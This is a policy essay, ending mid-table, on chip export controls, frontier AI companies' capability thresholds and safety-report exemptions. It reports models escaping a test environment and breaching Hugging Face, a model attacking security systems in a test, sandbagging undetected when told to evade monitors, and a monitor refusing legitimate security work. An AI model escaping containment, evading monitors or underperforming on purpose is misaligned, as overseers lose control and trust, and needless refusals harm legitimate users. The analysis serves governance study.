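Congress may set a stricter limit. In early December, its leaders agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act, which is not yet law, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months.

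### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia can argue it did exactly what the government asked, since BIS published precise limits and Nvidia openly sold products that met them. BIS also said it wanted to focus on the most advanced technology and not interfere unduly with trade, so it presumably expected companies to keep selling less powerful chips. The limit would give companies little guidance if every chip below it were still suspect.

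The rule was meant to limit China's access to computing power for military AI. The opposing argument is that a chip almost as good for training as the restricted ones defeats that purpose, even if it complies with the rule's wording. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, took this position in December 2023, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

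The best public evidence of what these chips made possible comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which was competitive with leading American models at the time. It reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. Its engineers wrote special software to manage communication between chips and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this task. Some of this would have been necessary with H100s too, so it is hard to tell how much the lower bandwidth hindered the company.

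DeepSeek's skilled team trained a very good model, DeepSeek-V3, on chips that the 2022 rule allowed. A stricter rule might not have prevented this, because DeepSeek could have used older chips or rented computing power abroad. Still, the controls seem to have hindered DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The argument that Nvidia circumvented the export controls is strongest for the A800 and H800, which kept all the processing power that the rule measured. It is weaker for the H20, which had about 85% less processing power than the H100 and was much worse for pre-training large models, though still very useful for running them. The RTX 4090D is only slightly slower than the card it replaced, but BIS had deliberately exempted gaming chips of that power, so selling it to gamers did not defeat the rule's purpose.

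### How long each revision took

| What the rules allowed | Rule that left the gap | Government response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| H20 | October 2023 | April 2025, reversed in July | 18 months |
| Renting chips in other countries | October 2022 | November 2026 | About 4 years |

Legal procedure was not the main cause of these delays. BIS can issue export rules without consulting the public first, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the H20. That letter came sixteen months after Raimondo's warning. BIS also knew about the rental problem early. In its 2023 rule, it cited reports that Chinese companies were using chips in data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers for suggestions.

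When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Those buyers had twice that long to stockpile A800 and H800 chips. A later rule can stop new sales but does not remove the chips buyers already have. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after the government ended sales of the H800s it used.

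## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies' own safety policies depend on what a model can do, which is harder to measure than whether a chip exceeds a published export limit. A typical policy describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to certain safeguards before it releases a model with that ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that these policies also tend to include conditions for halting development and a commitment to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities.

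A capability threshold is a function-based definition, so a developer can't avoid it by renaming a model or training it with less compute. OpenAI's policy, for example, applies to a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, however little compute its training took. The weakness is that the company writes the definition, runs the tests and decides whether its own model meets the definition.

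These policies began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibited misleading statements about whether they do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The companies still choose their own thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor because a company may adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

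### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The table summarises the cybersecurity thresholds, where a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

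| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
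| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model against theft; have safeguards against misuse before releasing it; have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contribute to cyberdefence | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

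The word "including" makes the definition of High fairly open, since a model could remove some other bottleneck and still qualify. The zero-day test for Critical is much stricter because a model must meet several conditions at once. Read literally, it would not cover a model that found devastating flaws in every major web browser but could not exploit minor ones. The test for novel attacks does not require a model to exploit minor flaws, and a model could pass it without discovering any new flaw. However, OpenAI does not define "novel", so it is unclear whether the test covers attacks that combine familiar techniques in a new order, as many real attacks do.

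The duty to "halt" at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, which it writes itself. The framework also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had detailed standards only for High, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first "High" in cybersecurity

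In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but expected models to cross it soon. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, explains how the company classified it. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill. A model that fails any of the benchmarks probably lacks the ability described by the High threshold, but one that passes all three may still lack it,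 because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an intruder.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. It scored 90% on the consistency benchmark, up from 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, so the three-point gain may have helped to change the classification.

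Other evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave the model scenarios that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of them. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reports.

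### "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore SB 53. It argued that a model at the High level needed safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the policy requires these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

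Four passages of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | What it contains | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for High cyber ability | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project |
| Risks from High cyber ability | A model that also has long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's controls | OpenAI |
| Planned response to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mostly the Midas Project |
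| Ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | Evidence that the model cannot carry out such tasks autonomously | Neither fully |

OpenAI's reading fits the likely purpose of the safeguards against misalignment. They are presumably there to deal with the risk introduced by the words "in conjunction with", which is the only risk in that row that comes from the model's own conduct. If the model cannot act alone for long, that risk is small and the safeguards achieve little. But OpenAI put the condition in its description of the risk and left it out of the list of duties, where a reader would look for it.

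The passage on sufficient safeguards suggests a better reading than either side's. On this reading, OpenAI had to prepare a report on misalignment safeguards even if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but it could have satisfied that duty with tests showing that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But in Irregular's tests it often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.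 The framework also sets a high bar for long-range autonomy. The model must be able to complete an attack of the kind described under High without anyone directing it, including deceiving people where necessary.

OpenAI was cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber ability because it could not rule out that this ability was High. For autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability, although its tests were weaker. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even under its own interpretation.

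Whether OpenAI had complied probably depended on which interpretation was used. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

### Voluntary and legal frameworks

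SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

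The new document repeats the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber offence, but it leaves out most of the specific duties. OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards and to not releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document omits the instruction to halt development at Critical and the line about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, although it does cover some internal risks. The Midas Project would have had a weaker legal case on the same facts if the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had begun in June instead of February.

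Anthropic similarly uses a compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary policy.

The legal force of a promise depends partly on a label, because the company decides which of its documents to call its framework under the law. A reasonable argument for allowing this is that if every published promise were enforceable, companies would promise less, and the public would lose commitments that go further than the law. But most readers who see a company promise to halt development will not know to check whether the promise is in the enforceable document.

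### The dispute over Critical in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and classified as High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston said a plain reading pointed to Critical, but noted the phrase "of all severity levels". The models had used zero-days, but perhaps not the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

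The incident is strong evidence that the models could work without human intervention. It is weaker evidence on the other conditions, since an attack on one company does not show that a model can break into "many" well-defended systems. Using a zero-day is not enough either, because OpenAI's earlier explanation of High already included models that develop working zero-day exploits. The incident fits the test for novel attacks better, because the models had a general goal and found their own way to pursue it. The only open questions on that test are whether their strategy was new and whether their target was hardened.

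OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so even OpenAI's own reading now required safeguards against misalignment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the escaped model had not been monitored because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

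OpenAI could instead have based its argument on the framework's wording. The duty applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and running a model through a security test is arguably not deployment. The framework allows OpenAI to cover a model earlier in its development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, but leaves that judgement to the company. A model could therefore fall outside the duty during the tests meant to find out how dangerous it is.

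### Astra

During that dispute, OpenAI was testing a stronger model called Astra, which was not involved in the breach. Astra's classification changed within a month.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggests Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
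| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted the large run it had paused |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published its August notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion, when it had preliminary test results and expert opinions. By September it had much more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed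 GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too.

This is convincing evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not clearly meet every part of the definition. OpenAI gives two main examples of hardened systems, but the definition requires "many", and OpenAI does not explain how it tested for "all severity levels". Its summary leaves out severity levels and describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This definition is sensible and easier to apply than the original, but it is also looser, which strengthens the outsiders' case about the July incident.

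#### Whether OpenAI halted development

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified standards for that level. In August, OpenAI halted only part of the work. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required stronger isolation for any code that Astra wrote and ran, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. Work that met these requirements could continue, with priority for safety research, but a significant amount stayed on hold.

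OpenAI can defend not halting development completely on two grounds. First, the duty to halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and until September OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have. By the time it designated Astra Critical, it had new security requirements in place. Second, a complete halt could have been counterproductive, because "development" presumably includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and testing whether it does.

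The first defence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice in February, when it treated "cannot rule out" as enough to require the safeguards for High. If it had done the same in August, the duty to halt would have applied from the 7th. OpenAI probably treated the two cases differently because a company can release its product under the safeguards for High but not under a halt.

Outsiders also can't easily tell when the duty ended. The framework never contained a standard for Critical, so the public had only OpenAI's description of its new measures and its conclusion that they were sufficient. OpenAI announced the designation and the adequacy of the safeguards on the same day, four days after it had restarted the large training run. The substantial delay therefore came from the suspicion that preceded the designation, rather than from the designation.

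OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting misuse and staying within its instructions. One earlier test gave models a very hard task to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. When OpenAI asked it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests that instructed the model to misbehave, so it does not show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

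#### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company wanted to revise it because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text and covers training as well as release.

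OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it designated Astra as Critical in September, it still quoted the April 2025 definition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, described a framework to codify the company's new practices as still in progress. It proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

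OpenAI's 2025 framework requires precautions only after the company finds that a model has a dangerous ability. If every frontier training run needed a safety case, OpenAI would have to justify each run whether or not it had made that finding. Disputes over "all severity levels" would then matter less, though people would still have to agree on which runs count as frontier.

### Models that speed up AI research

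For some abilities, waiting until a model has them may be too late. One is the ability to speed up AI research, because a company whose models improve faster has less time to prepare for the next one. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement covers a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to confirm the pace, it could be three generations further on. The framework therefore has an alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which a model could meet before the acceleration has been observed.

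The lower threshold, High, is meant to give earlier warning. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only duty listed for this threshold is to protect the model against theft. OpenAI does write that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical requires, but, as with long-range autonomy, it puts this in its description of the risk rather than in the list of duties.

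OpenAI's framework also requires additional safeguards during development if the company expects a model to reach the Critical level for any ability it tracks. This gives the company time to prepare. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test results, and a company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could predict slower progress.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results, assesses its level and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and chooses the group's members. The company's leaders can decide without the group, though a committee of the board can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. The leaders also decide when to release products, which gives them a reason to avoid strict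 classifications. OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that they will sometimes classify a model strictly anyway.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework gives its formal powers to the advisory group and the company's leaders, so a change to the team would not alter who decides, but it could affect how much evidence they have.

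OpenAI can also change the definitions. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, saying that it would address political manipulation through its rules for users and other policies, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. No level of persuasive ability now triggers safeguards under the framework. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these conditions, a model could require weaker safeguards than before although its abilities had not changed.

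Outsiders have some influence over the evidence. Irregular and two government institutes tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and in November 2026 four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began working inside OpenAI as assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, says they independently evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This should make it harder for the company to overlook inconvenient results. But an assessor who thinks a model is Critical can only report it, and OpenAI still decides the classification.

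A company could classify a model correctly and still apply inadequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 framework mostly does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

### "Has reached", "cannot rule out" and "expected"

The treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra depended partly on the wording that links a capability to a duty. The table compares three wordings for a hypothetical policy on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. "Yes" means the safeguards are required.

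| What the company knows | The model "has reached" the threshold | The company "cannot rule out" that it has | It has reached the threshold, or the company expects a model to do so soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has watched the model carry out such an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model passes every test, but the tests are easier than real attacks | No | Yes | Arguable |
| It has barely tested the model | No | Yes | Arguable |
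| The model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass | No | No | No, unless a stronger model is close |
| The model fails that test, but its successor will probably pass within months | No | No | Yes |

The third row shows the best reason to use "cannot rule out". If a policy applies only once a model has reached a threshold, a company can postpone its duties by testing less, or by demanding more proof each time a model passes a test. Under "cannot rule out", the duties stay in place when testing is weak, so the company has a reason to test well. The wording also suits models that may underperform on purpose, since a low score from such a model is poor evidence that it lacks an ability. OpenAI applies the same principle to its monitoring. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can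 establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm.

Nobody can completely rule out anything, though, so the wording works only if the company has decided beforehand what would count as ruling out an ability, as OpenAI did for High with its three benchmarks. The company can still make those tests so difficult that even a dangerous model fails one, so an outsider would need to examine the tests as well as the scores.

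Precaution also has drawbacks, including for users. OpenAI tested its cybersecurity monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, and only 24% of the answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. The figure may be quite different in ordinary use, but the model will refuse or delay some security professionals' legitimate work because of an ability it might not have.

OpenAI "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex as High without finding that it was High. A company that does this could claim that it adopted the safeguards voluntarily and that it can choose which ones to apply. OpenAI did not make this argument in February, but in August it did not apply the full duty to halt to a model that might have been Critical. A policy could prevent this problem by stating that a model counts as High or Critical until the company has ruled that level out, with the same duties as for a model found to be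 at that level.

For Critical, that would mean halting development because of a suspicion, and companies might become slower to admit their suspicions. A more workable rule would attach different duties to different degrees of evidence. A company that could not rule out Critical would have to isolate the model, monitor all its activity and stop any training that made it more capable, while continuing safety tests. If the company then confirmed the ability, it would have to obtain an outside assessment before resuming that training. OpenAI voluntarily did much of what the first step would require in August. Putting these duties in the framework would give the next company leader who faced the same choice less room to decide otherwise.

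## Exemptions for open-source, research, preview and non-frontier releases

OpenAI's safety policy applies to a model based on what it can do, but other duties depend on the type of release. A company might have to write a safety report only for a "frontier" model, or only once a model has left its "experimental" stage. Laws also exempt open-source software and scientific research. These labels describe a product's status, which a company can often choose without changing what the product does or who can use it.

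### GPT-4.1 and "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the system card, or safety report, that it normally publishes with a new model. According to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

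Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. GPT-4.1 might have been riskier, and outsiders had no report to check. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a blog post on the release, adds that a faster and cheaper model can create new risks by making a harmful activity practical or profitable. The post still considers the extra risk from GPT-4.1 very low. It objects mainly to the precedent, because OpenAI had not published even one sentence confirming that it had run its usual tests.

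In May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model, and was no more intelligent than o3. A new way of interacting, such as live voice, can bring risks that earlier tests didn't cover. But GPT-4.1 had other improvements that could help someone search for flaws in software. Developers could give it up to a million tokens at once, enough for an entire codebase, and according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025), it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering benchmark. There was also no safety report on o3 when GPT-4.1 came out, because OpenAI released o3 two days later.

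On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a website with safety scores for its models. GPT-4.1 did well on ordinary harmful requests but scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) had reported a score of 0.37 for GPT-4o on the same test in February, though OpenAI may have changed how it ran the test since then.

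OpenAI's website *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. It has no results on dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks, so it does not show whether GPT-4.1 was riskier than GPT-4o in that respect. OpenAI describes the scores as a snapshot to read alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

### GPT-4.5 and the meanings of "frontier"

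OpenAI had used the same phrase two months earlier, in the original GPT-4.5 system card of 27 February 2025: "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes in *GPT-4.5* that the version OpenAI linked from its launch announcement did not have the phrase. OpenAI's reason for the label was that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities and did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous abilities. Interconnects disagreed with the label because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try.

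The phrase did not exempt GPT-4.5 from anything. OpenAI published a full report, rated the model as medium risk overall, and had METR and Apollo Research test it. The case is useful mainly for showing that "frontier" can mean many things.

| Meaning of "frontier" | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than the company's reasoning models | No, on many benchmarks | No, on most tests of dangerous abilities |
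| More capable than the best models of mid-2023 | Yes | Yes |
| The company's largest model so far | No | Yes |
| Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Unknown | Probably |

The last row gives the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Interconnects cites estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Outside researchers put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4.5 would be well above the threshold.

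The second row matters because OpenAI, Google and other companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on major releases more powerful than the current frontier. The pledge gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. It covered GPT-4.1 if "current" means the frontier as of 2023. But if the frontier moves with each new model, a company could release one very strong model and then not have to publish reports on anything weaker, even if the weaker models were more dangerous than any that existed when it made the pledge.

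Companies need some exemption for minor releases because they update their models often, and a full report on each update would take safety staff away from the models that most need testing. A rule could let a company skip the full report if it published a short comparison with a model it had already reported on, covering changes in abilities, safeguards and who has access. For GPT-4.1, the comparison would have included the coding scores and the million-token context limit. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a minor release, its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card.

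### "Experimental" and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called the model "experimental" and introduced Gemini 2.5 as "our most intelligent AI model". Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 22 days later.

| Date in 2025 | What people could use | What Google had published about safety tests |
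|---|---|---|
| 25 March | "Experimental" version, in the Gemini app for paying subscribers | No report |
| 29 March | The same version, for all free users of the app | No report |
| 16 April | "Preview" version | A short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | "Preview" version | A 17-page card with results of specific tests |

9to5Google reported the extension to free users four days after launch. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, the preview was essentially the same model as the experimental version.

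Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, said on 3 April that Google had not published a report because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests and used experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said it would publish the model card when the model was ready for production. But Google had just offered the model to hundreds of millions of people, far more than the few thousand volunteers a limited trial might have. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

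On 29 August 2025, about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, argues that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" does not remove the company's obligations. It asks Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for safety reports. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks.

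The Seoul commitments support the complaint about outside testers more than the accusation of late publication. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to be transparent about the process, but the passages that the critics quote set no deadline for a report, and Google says it tested the model before deployment. Signatories also promised to explain how governments and others were involved in assessing risks, if at all. Google did not answer when reporters asked about this in April (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In August, it told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

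Companies never publish a report for some models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only". If a company has to publish only once a model leaves the experimental stage, it can avoid publishing by replacing the model before then.

Reports can also be late for reasons other than the label. According to TIME, OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4 more than a month after the model's July release.

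### When a release counts in law

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but California and the EU now have binding rules on when a release is covered. In both, coverage does not depend on whether the company calls the release experimental.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and it must publish a transparency report by then. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which is part of what the parliamentarians wanted from Google.

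Under SB 53, giving a model to others does not count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception is sensible, because without it outside testers could not examine a model until the company had finished its report. But Doshi's explanation shows how a company might stretch it. If Google released another experimental model to all its free users, this time one above California's compute threshold, it could claim that its primary purpose was to collect feedback. Every product collects feedback, though, and a post about getting the model to more people quickly would be good evidence of a different purpose.

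A numerical limit would leave less to argue about. The exception could cover releases to up to perhaps a thousand testers whom the company has selected and told about the risks. A larger release would count as deployment whatever its purpose.

SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. Google said in 2025 that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Kahn and Nolan report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried this would leave out versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. A version with new cybersecurity skills should count as substantially modified, but a company could describe it as another member of the same family.

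The AI Act's duties depend mainly on whether a company has placed a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore have counted as placed on the market from its first general release in the EU, although the Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Google and OpenAI have signed, explains how companies can meet those duties. Under the code, a company should give the AI Office a safety report on a model with systemic risk by the time it places the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The public may get only a summary, so the EU approach gives regulators more information than it gives outside researchers.

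### Models used only inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not cover the period when only the company's own staff and software use a model. This period can be long. According to Interconnects, OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 long before releasing it and used it to help train other models in the meantime. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as in the Hugging Face breach, where one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased.

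SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight while being used internally. The developer must also review its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. It must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, but it does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never deploys.

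EU law is less clear. A recital in the AI Act says that duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a large unreleased model to generate training data for its commercial chatbot might call this process internal. The AI Office could answer that the chatbot would not exist in its current form without that process. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports the AI Office, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

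Companies produce many intermediate versions of a model, and they have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so the law can't reasonably treat every internal test as a release. Legal duties could instead depend on what the model can access and do. A company might need a written risk assessment before it lets a model change the company's own code, use the internet or work without someone approving each action. The assessment would also have to cover tests in isolated environments if the model might be able to escape them. A rule based only on how many employees use a model would miss a dangerous model that only three researchers were testing.

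### Open-source licences

The AI Act has two exemptions for open source. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules. Article 53(2) exempts providers of general-purpose models from some of their duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The table shows how these rules apply to five products under such a licence.

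| Product | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Spam filter | The Act does not apply |
| Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring software | None, because it is high-risk |
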